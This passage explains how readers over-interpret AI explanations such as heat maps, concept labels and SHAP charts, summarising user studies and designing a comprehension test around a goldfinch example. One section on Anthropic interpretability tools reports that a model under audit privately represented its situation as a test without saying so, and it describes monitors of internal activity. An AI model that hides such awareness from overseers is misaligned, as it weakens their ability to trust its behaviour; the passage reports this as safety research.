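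Margeloiu and colleagues also found evidence against these models without using heat maps. They trained models to predict a single concept from a knee X-ray, then grade arthritis from that concept alone. For one such concept, the true value predicted the grade with a typical error of 0.78. When they trained both stages together, the model's value for that concept predicted the grade with an error of only 0.45, so it must have carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself. Training the stages separately gave an error of 0.79, about the same as using the true value.

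The four tests won't always agree, and the combinations mean different things:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Editing the beak matters, but no classifier finds beaks in the activity | The output depends on some property of the beak. The concept may be present in a form that the classifier missed. |
| A classifier finds beaks, but removing them changes nothing | The information is there. Either this output doesn't use it, or another part of the network also carries it. |
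| Removal lowers the score, but carrots trigger the same activity | The model uses something broader than a beak. |
| Removal lowers the score, beaks of many kinds trigger the activity, and carrots and hooks don't | Good evidence for the concept of a beak, over the range of pictures tried. |

### Names that readers take too far

An analyst who has found a concept usually shows it to others as a name or a few example pictures. Readers can over-interpret these as easily as they can a heat map.

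Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that labels a cat as a carnivore, with the explanation that it detected "whiskers". The cat in the photograph has whiskers, so a reader assumes that the model responded to them, but it might have responded to long blades of grass in the background. The explanation names the internal representation but not the part of the image that caused it, whereas a heat map shows the part of the image but not the representation. Channel 361 is close to a real example. Anybody who had seen it respond only to pumas would have called it "whiskers", but it also responds to a spider's web.

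A unit's label may depend on which photos are used to choose it. Ramaswamy and colleagues used software to label 123 units in the same scene network twice, with a different photo collection each time, and 60 of the units got very different labels. One unit was labeled a "pool table" detector with the first collection and a "horse" detector with the second.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people can use concept explanations. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees and excluded those who had misunderstood the task, leaving 192. Everyone watched training videos, then decided which of five attributes mattered to the network that classified animals as Peeky or Stretchy. One group saw concepts that an algorithm had found, each shown as example pictures with regions highlighted. A second group saw pictures sorted by the network's answer and certainty, with no explanation. A third saw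 each animal gradually change until the network's answer changed.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Correct about colour | Correct about background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with highlighted regions | 32% | 32% | 19% |
| Sorted pictures | 81% | 59% | 96% |
| Animals that gradually change | 85% | 82% | 79% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the concepts made people do worse than chance. Many expected an important attribute to be highlighted completely and every time. One complained that every picture had "minimally the entire animal highlighted", which doesn't help people decide between colour, shape and posture. These concepts were unnamed and only weakly related to the network's output, so clearer ones might do better. The result is still a good reason to show people sorted pictures first.

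The third group also made mistakes about the background. The changing pictures altered the background by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the legs. Twenty-one people noticed the background change, and 12 of them wrongly decided that the background mattered to the model, when the change was an accident in the display.

People do better when they know what to look for. Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a black border around a picture had affected a classifier's prediction. People shown separate concept maps and example pictures recognised 89% of the cases in which it had and 73% of those in which it hadn't. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing, although that group was the most confident. People did best with the concept display but rated it the least clear of the five tested. The question named a single,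 obvious feature, which makes the task much easier than discovering an unknown one.

Adding more concepts to an explanation soon stops helping. In a study of 125 people by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation had eight, and 57% when it had 32. With eight concepts they predicted the model's answer 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw example pictures instead.

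### When a bad sign looks harmless

Readers may understand an explanation correctly and still miss a problem it reveals. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people pictures of someone near a railway track, each with an AI's decision about whether the situation was dangerous. Five more pictures illustrated the concept behind each decision. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose what those five pictures had in common.

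Four features either matched the original picture or varied: the person's distance from the track, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. If all five pictures have the same background, the AI presumably includes the background in its concept of danger, and it may fail at another stretch of track. If the concept is good, the pictures should show the person at the same distance from the track but against different backgrounds.

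| Feature | Average rating of the AI when the feature stayed the same | When it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People's ratings didn't differ significantly between the repeated and varied backgrounds, and the slight difference was in favor of the repeated one, which should have been rated lower. Forty of the 59 people gave practically the same ratings in both cases, 14 preferred the repeated background and five preferred the varied one. When the AI got the distance wrong, people rated it higher if the background matched. They had all watched a video explaining that pictures can be too similar and that this casts doubt on whether the AI will work in new situations.

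Müller and Klausing suggest that people judged whether each feature was relevant to danger, which is easier than judging what the AI had represented, and ignored the background because it wasn't relevant. An earlier railway study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found a similar preference for close matches. People marked the AI down as much when the pictures showed various actions on the track as when every picture showed the same wrong action. The participants were novices, and a railway safety expert might notice more. But an exactly repeated background is much easier to spot than, say, sunny weather in every picture.

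### Explanations that don't add up to the model's answer

An explanation may leave out concepts needed to account for the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja tested for this in seven methods that find concepts automatically. They multiplied each concept's strength by its importance, added up the results, and compared the sums with the model's actual scores. The two should roughly match if the concepts account for the output.

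The measure was first tested on explanations whose quality was already known. An explanation copied from the model's own last layer should get a perfect score, and one with random concepts should score badly. The measure behaved this way, but two earlier ones didn't. One gave a perfect score to an explanation with random importances because it ignored the importances. The other rated completely random explanations above perfect ones in some respects.

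None of the seven methods was faithful by the new measure. In a task with about a hundred kinds of object, the best explanation put roughly 20% of the probability on wrong answers, and the worst put 93%. In a task of guessing people's ages from photographs, one method's sums were off by an average of 3.7 years and another's by 32.6.

These results are poor partly because the standard is strict. An explanation had to reproduce the scores for every class from only five concepts per class. But four of the methods matched the model's top answer about 99% of the time, and individual concepts in an unfaithful explanation may still be real. However, a reader who sees five convincing concepts next to an answer will assume that those concepts produced it, and Kumar and Ahuja show that this assumption is usually wrong.

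### Putting a language model's activity into words

Researchers now often use software to describe a language model's internal activity in words. These descriptions are easy to read, so a wrong or irrelevant word can look like a finding about what the model was representing.

The J-lens, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, lists words for the concepts that a language model represents partway through its calculations. To do this, it averages how the model's activity at many positions in a text affects later steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version learns to discard the worst groups of positions and then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably listed the intermediate steps that the model used in its reasoning. They present the work as preliminary, but it means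 that some words in the older lists were artifacts of the tool.

Anthropic has also trained models to write whole descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. The first turns a piece of internal activity into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are true or that a person can understand, so in principle it could produce text that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads human readers.

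The descriptions became more informative as training went on. They could reveal, for instance, what the model had inferred about a user's occupation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods, including changing the prompt, which is the first of the four tests applied to text. Anyone who reads "the user is a nurse" in a description can test it the same way, by changing the clues to the user's job and checking whether the description and the model's answer change too.

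Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team is concerned that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, so it now sees improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect the model's internal activity as more urgent.

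## Measuring and correcting misreadings

A designer who has listed the conclusions readers may draw beyond what a heat map shows can question readers to find out how many draw them. A quiz that covers only what the map shows can miss these misreadings, because a reader can answer every question correctly and still believe, for example, that the model has a concept of a beak.

### A test for the beak map

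A test could show readers the goldfinch photograph, its heat map and this caption: "Covering the brightest patch, around the beak, with a grey square lowered the goldfinch score from 0.90 to 0.50." It could then mix four questions that readers can answer from this display with four that they can't. Each question would start with "Based only on what is shown here" and include "cannot tell from this explanation" as a choice.

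| Question | Other choices | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which patch changed the goldfinch score most when covered? | beak, wing, branch | beak |
| Did covering that patch raise or lower the score? | raised, lowered, no change | lowered |
| What was the score with the patch covered? | 0.90, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50 |
| What did the software put over the patch? | grey square, blur, piece of sky | grey square |
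| Does the program recognise beaks? | yes, no | cannot tell |
| What about the patch affected the score? | its colour, its shape, both | cannot tell |
| How would the score change if the beak were blue? | rise, fall, stay the same | cannot tell |
| Would covering the beak lower the score in most goldfinch photographs? | yes, no | cannot tell |

The test needs the first four questions because a person who always chose "cannot tell" would otherwise get a perfect score. The question about the blue beak checks whether people mistake an attribution for the effect of some other change to the feature. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains.

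In a hypothetical example, 60 readers take the test and give 240 answers to the four out-of-scope questions. In 170 of those, the reader answers as if the map supported an answer, so the over-reading rate is 170 ÷ 240, or 71%. The same readers get 204 of the 240 in-scope answers right, or 85%.

The 71% is hard to interpret without the 85%. Someone answering at random would choose "cannot tell" a third of the time on the two questions with three choices and a quarter of the time on the two with four. That averages 29%, which is also how often these readers chose it. Their in-scope score of 85% shows that they were reading the display and not clicking at random.

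The total also hides which claims people added. Say the 170 answers break down like this:

| Out-of-scope question | Answered as if supported, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Recognises beaks | 52 |
| Colour or shape | 45 |
| Blue beak | 41 |
| Most goldfinch photographs | 32 |

Only the first row is about a concept, and its 52 answers should be split into "yes" and "no". If 46 readers said "yes" and six said "no", the over-attribution rate is 46 out of 60, or 77%. The other six made the opposite mistake, because the map doesn't show that the program lacks the concept either. A designer who counts only "yes" answers as mistakes could write a warning that makes everyone answer "no" and consider it a success.

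Each reader gives four answers, and a person who over-reads one question will probably over-read the next, so it would be wrong to treat the 240 answers as 240 independent people. It is safer to give each reader a score from 0 to 4. The average here is 170 ÷ 60 = 2.83. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval is

2.83 ± 1.96 × 1.2 ÷ √60 = 2.83 ± 0.30,

or roughly 63% to 78% of the four questions.

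A comparison group that sees only the photograph and the answer "goldfinch" is also useful. People tend to assume that a classifier decides as they would, so many may say that it recognises beaks without having seen a map. If 70% of this group say "yes" and 77% of those shown a map do, the map has added little to the belief, but it hasn't corrected it either.

### Clear charts, confident mistakes

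In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Everyone saw four explanations of a program that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of the statements. Each explanation was for a different patient and disease, so that people couldn't carry information from one to the next.

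The bar chart of feature importance showed how much each measurement mattered to the model overall, so it wasn't a feature attribution for one patient. It didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk, so readers couldn't use it to judge statements such as "increasing someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk."

People understood some explanations much better than others. They correctly judged 85% of the answerable statements with a map of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a sentence describing the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and 50% with the full model. They did worse on the unanswerable statements, scoring highest with the sentence about the smallest change, at 39%, and significantly lower with the other three explanations. People who did well on the answerable statements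 were no better at spotting the unanswerable ones.

Xuan and colleagues' study gives good evidence that a clear chart doesn't protect against over-reading, but weaker evidence that clarity causes it. They conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more readily people over-read it, but their results only partly support this. The two clearest explanations did lead to more over-reading than the sentence about the smallest change. But people over-read the full model, which was the hardest to understand, about as much as the two clearest explanations, with no significant difference from either.

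People also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 72 for answerable statements and 67 for unanswerable ones, a small drop given how much worse the answers were. For the bar chart and the full model, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" on an unanswerable statement were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

Some of that gap could come from unsure people picking "cannot infer" to avoid committing themselves. This probably wasn't common, since the less confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times out of eight, compared with 1.88). A more serious problem is that people may have answered some of the statements from everyday knowledge. Many people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes, so they may have marked that statement true without misreading the bars. A reader of the beak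 map may also know that goldfinches don't have blue beaks. One way to check is to ask people which part of the display led them to their answer.

### Right predictions from the wrong idea

A common alternative is to show people new inputs and ask them to predict the model's answers. This is useful because a person who can predict the model's mistakes can avoid them, but people can also predict well for the wrong reasons.

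Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more accurate attributions help people predict. They used meaningless lines so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. Each line was a random walk of 200 points with a peak or dip, 30 points long, added somewhere. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in class A and lines with an added dip in class B. A heat map marked the added part, and people needed it to know where to look because the rest of the line had random peaks and dips of similar size.

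The researchers then made some of the maps wrong by sliding the marked region sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. Two hundred people each saw maps with only one of these levels of overlap. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Marked region correct | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern afterwards |
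|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 100%, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Every group had a heat map, so the study can't show whether the bad maps misled people or just didn't help.

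The results for perfect maps are more relevant to over-attribution. Twenty-three of those 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 described the peaks and dips. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. All 23 would have counted as understanding the model if they had been judged only on their predictions. The nine may have had the wrong idea, or they may have learned the right one but been unable to describe it, which is hard with abstract lines.

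This experiment also nearly isolates the step from knowing where the important feature is to knowing what it is. The perfect maps marked exactly the right place, but people had to work out which property of that place mattered, and 31 of the 51 named a wrong one. Readers of the beak map face the same problem, but they may not notice that they are guessing because they already have a word for the highlighted part of the photograph.

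As with the shaded loan table, people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they could predict. Of the people shown perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of those shown the worst maps, who predicted barely better than chance.

A prediction test can also go wrong if people can see the attribution while they answer, because anyone who adds up the positive and negative bars of a SHAP chart can work out the answer without knowing anything else about the model. The students who thought aloud for Bin Rawshan and colleagues did this, and the larger online study measured how common it was. Everyone practised on ten cases per session, then predicted 18 with the explanation on screen and 18 without it. The researchers inferred each person's strategy from their answers and set aside the roughly 14% of participants whose answers looked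 random.

When positive and negative bars were on screen, all the remaining participants fitted the adding strategy. Without the bars, only 32% to 65% still did, depending on the dataset, apparently by remembering which way each column had pushed the prediction before. The others relied on a few columns that seemed to matter in general, as did people who had never seen an explanation.

People whose bars showed only the size of each column's importance used a wider range of strategies while the explanation was on screen:

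| Strategy | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Guess each column's direction from earlier cases, then add up | 37–39% |
| Use a few favourite columns and ignore the explanation | 22–35% |
| Recall cases with similar values in the most important columns | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the importance scores alone | 3–7% |

Prediction tests should use new inputs without showing the attributions. For the goldfinch program, people could predict its answers for a heron, a goldfinch with its head turned away, and a carrot on a branch. They should also explain each prediction, because the prediction alone won't show whether they based it on beaks or on orange cones.

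These strategies concern tables, where every column already has a name. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that with an image heat map, people have to turn the marked region into a concept before they can reason with it. Their model omits that step, so it can't explain over-attribution.

### Placebo explanations

A *placebo explanation* looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. Comparing how people respond to the two separates the effect of the scores from the effect of seeing any chart. Lai and Tan added random highlights to a classifier's predictions about hotel reviews and found that even these persuaded people.

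Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested placebo explanations on 796 people recruited online. Two models predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made the second less accurate in New York. People saw a bar chart for each model and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. Some saw SHAP values, others saw the weights of simpler models, and the placebo group saw bars of random length.

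People shown random bars should have been right half the time. They were right 49.5% of the time with the smaller set of 19 columns, but 60.2% of the time with eight more columns. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people picked the model with the smaller error shown on screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on that. This shortcut gives the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with the smaller set and six of the ten with the larger one, which closely matches both figures. The researchers offer this explanation as speculation that needs its own experiment.

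In the larger set, people with SHAP values were right 69.5% of the time, which is 19.5 points better than a coin toss and 9.3 points better than the placebo group. In the smaller set, they beat the placebo group by only 3.1 points. The placebo comparison shows that a good part of SHAP's apparent benefit came from something else on the screen.

To make a placebo for the beak map, the designer moves the bright patch to a random place, such as the wing. The designer shows this map to a separate group and tells them afterwards that it was fake. The difference between the groups can be misleading. If 77% of people with the real map say that the program recognises beaks, and 77% with the fake one say that it recognises wings, the difference is zero even though most people in both groups over-attribute. Designers should report both rates as well as the difference.

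Designers may use a language model in place of test readers because it is quick and cheap. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old, to evaluate written explanations of SHAP values for forecasts of household electricity use. Across five tasks, the models were no more accurate when they had the written explanation, but they reported more confidence. When estimating how far off a forecast was, for example, they were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The researchers used a placebo control and concluded that the added confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. This is a good reason to run a placebo test on written explanations, but it isn't evidence about human readers, whose confidence may rise more or less than the models'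 did.

These tests measure different things, so it makes sense to combine at least two of them:

| Test | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with "cannot tell" | Whether people go beyond the display | Additions that nobody thought to ask about |
| Predicting the model's output | Whether a person's idea of the model works | A wrong idea that gives right answers |
| Describing the model's rule | What people believe | Knowledge that is hard to put into words |
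| Placebo explanations | Whether the scores themselves made a difference | A misreading that is equally common with real and fake scores |

### Why more charts didn't help

When people can't answer a question from one chart, giving them another that contains the answer often doesn't help, Xuan and colleagues found in the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*. They showed nine people three explanations of one credit applicant's score and asked four questions about each: which three factors mattered most, whether a certain value helped or hurt the score, what would happen if that value rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50.

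None of the three explanations was enough to answer all four questions. One was a feature attribution, and another gave the smallest changes that would lead to approval. The third was an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) chart, a curve that shows how this applicant's score would change if only one factor varied.

People read what the charts showed quite accurately, but then drew conclusions the charts didn't support. All nine tried to rank the factors from the ICE curves, for example by choosing the steepest one, although the curves don't show how much each factor contributed to the current score. Seven assumed the factors in the smallest set of changes were the most important. Four treated a negative bar in the attribution as showing which way to change that factor.

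The researchers call such explanations *leaky*, borrowing a term from software for a simplification that fails when the details it hides start to matter. An attribution is not leaky for someone who asks which factor had the largest score, but it becomes leaky when they ask what would happen if their income rose, because the answer depends on how the software calculated the bars, which the chart doesn't show. The beak map is also leaky for anyone who asks what the program recognises, because the answer depends on everything the grey square removed.

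Next, people saw all three charts together, which gave them the information to answer every question. Most of them settled on a favourite chart and kept using it, and people who disliked a chart ignored it. One person had ranked the factors from the ICE curves, then found that the attribution seemed to match and took this as proof that the curves could be used for ranking.

A chatbot that supplied the right chart for each question did little better. One person read about the attribution chart and still said, "I would rather use ICE to find the information". The chatbot never explained why the first chart couldn't answer the question, so people had no reason to change their minds about it.

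### Telling people what a chart can't show

Research on teaching offers a better way to correct misreadings, the *refutation text*, which states a common misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot on this principle. When someone asks a question that the chart on screen can't answer, the chatbot first explains why, then shows a chart that can. Its notes on the attribution chart explain that the bars come from comparing the applicant with an average one, so the chart "does not predict what happens if you change your factors".

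An online study tested the chatbot with 316 people. Half saw attribution charts and half saw ICE charts. Within each half, one group saw only the chart and a short note on what it shows. A second group used a version of the chatbot that explained the chart's limits but showed no other charts. The third used the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Every question included the choice "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to the six that were out of scope. The table shows how often people chose it on those six.

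| What people had | Attribution chart | ICE chart |
|---|---|---|
| The chart and a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Also an explanation of its limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Also a chart that answered the question | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Every step in the table was a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy in the first row is very poor, given that random guessing among the answers about the attribution chart would have been right about 28% of the time. Participants did this poorly even though they had read in the instructions that the quiz was about whether the chart gave enough information.

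People got better at the questions that could be answered from the attribution chart. They answered 67.6% of these correctly with the chart alone, 79.2% with its limits explained and 80.4% with the full chatbot. This suggests that the chatbot didn't simply teach people to say "cannot tell" more often, which should have made them worse at these questions.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The chatbot groups spent six or seven extra minutes on the charts and had to ask at least five questions for each of two applicants. Their instructions were to find out what the chart could and couldn't show, and included suggested questions much like those in the quiz. The group with only the chart had none of this. Comparing the two chatbot groups is fairer because both had practice, and the extra chart added 16 points for attributions and 26 for ICE. The large study had no group that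 got extra charts without an explanation of the limits, so the evidence that extra charts don't work without one comes from the nine interviews.

Explaining the limits of an attribution chart also lowered people's ratings of it. People who saw the chart with only a note about its limits rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same chart without the note. Those who got both the note and a second chart that answered their question didn't rate the attribution chart lower. A company that judges its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore easily drop the note, when adding the second chart would have been better.

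Even with the full chatbot, people answered about a third of the out-of-scope questions as if the chart supported an answer. The study covers only a small part of what a designer of heat maps needs to know, because it used credit data with six named columns and none of its questions were about whether the model had a concept. People took the quiz straight after the practice, so the study didn't measure how much they would remember a week later.

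### Wording and layout for the beak map

The credit study suggests a layout for the goldfinch photograph with three parts: what the software did, what the map can't show, and some evidence that answers the question. The text could read as follows (the scores are invented):

One map shows how covering each patch of a photograph with a grey square changed a program's goldfinch score. Covering the brightest patch, around the beak, lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.50. The map doesn't show whether the program recognises beaks, because the square removed the beak's colour, its shape and some of the feathers around it, and any of these could have mattered. In tests that changed one thing at a time, the score was 0.88 with the beak painted grey, 0.52 with a yellow leaf in its place and 0.87 with the tip of a carrot in its place. These results are for this photograph only.

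The edited pictures should appear next to the map, each with its score. The map should stay in view so that people can connect the limit with the picture it applies to. The title does not use phrases such as "what the AI sees" or "where the AI looks", which can lead people to imagine a person studying the bird. The caption uses "beak" only to describe where the patch is.

The note names the misreading because readers of a general warning such as "interpret with caution" wouldn't know which belief to give up. It also explains why the misreading is wrong, as a refutation text would. The carrot is included to prevent a new misreading that the other edits could cause. Someone who sees that a grey beak works and a yellow leaf doesn't may decide that the program has learned the shape of a beak. The carrot shows that, in this position at least, another pointed object works almost as well.

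Most of this is extrapolation from the credit study:

| Choice | What supports it | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| State the edit and both scores | It describes exactly what the software did. | That people will add less to it |
| Name one misreading and explain why the map can't support it | Explaining the limits of the attribution chart raised correct "cannot tell" answers from 28.7% to 49.7%. | That it works for photographs and concepts, and as printed text that nobody asked for |
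| Show edited photographs | Adding a chart that answered the question raised them again, to 65.7%. | That edited photographs work as well as a second chart |
| Mention only one or two limits | Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limit would overload people. | That a short list works better, which they didn't test |

The change from a chatbot to printed text may matter most. In the credit study, people read about a limit just after asking a question it applied to. The writer of a printed note has to guess the question, and people who never wondered about beaks may skip the note. On a web page, the designer could put the likely questions on buttons that show the answers when clicked. That is closer to what the researchers tested, and the clicks would also record what people wanted to know.

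There is somewhat more evidence for the edited photographs. In the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, people did far better with images of gradually changing animals than with highlighted concepts, although a tiny accidental change in the background misled some of them. Each edit should therefore change only one thing in the photograph.

The test from the start of this section can also be used to check whether the new layout works. One group would see the map with its original caption, another would see the map with the note about beaks, and a third would see the whole layout. With 60 readers in each group and the same spread of scores as before, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 15 percentage points in over-reading from one group to another. The first drop in the credit study was 21 points, so the test would probably detect an effect of that size.

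The third group can use the edited photographs to answer the question about colour and shape for this goldfinch, so if the test reused the photograph, the correct answer would be different for that group. All three groups should instead answer questions about a new bird, shown with only an ordinary heat map. To find out whether the lesson lasts, a designer can invite the same people back a week later and show them a heron.
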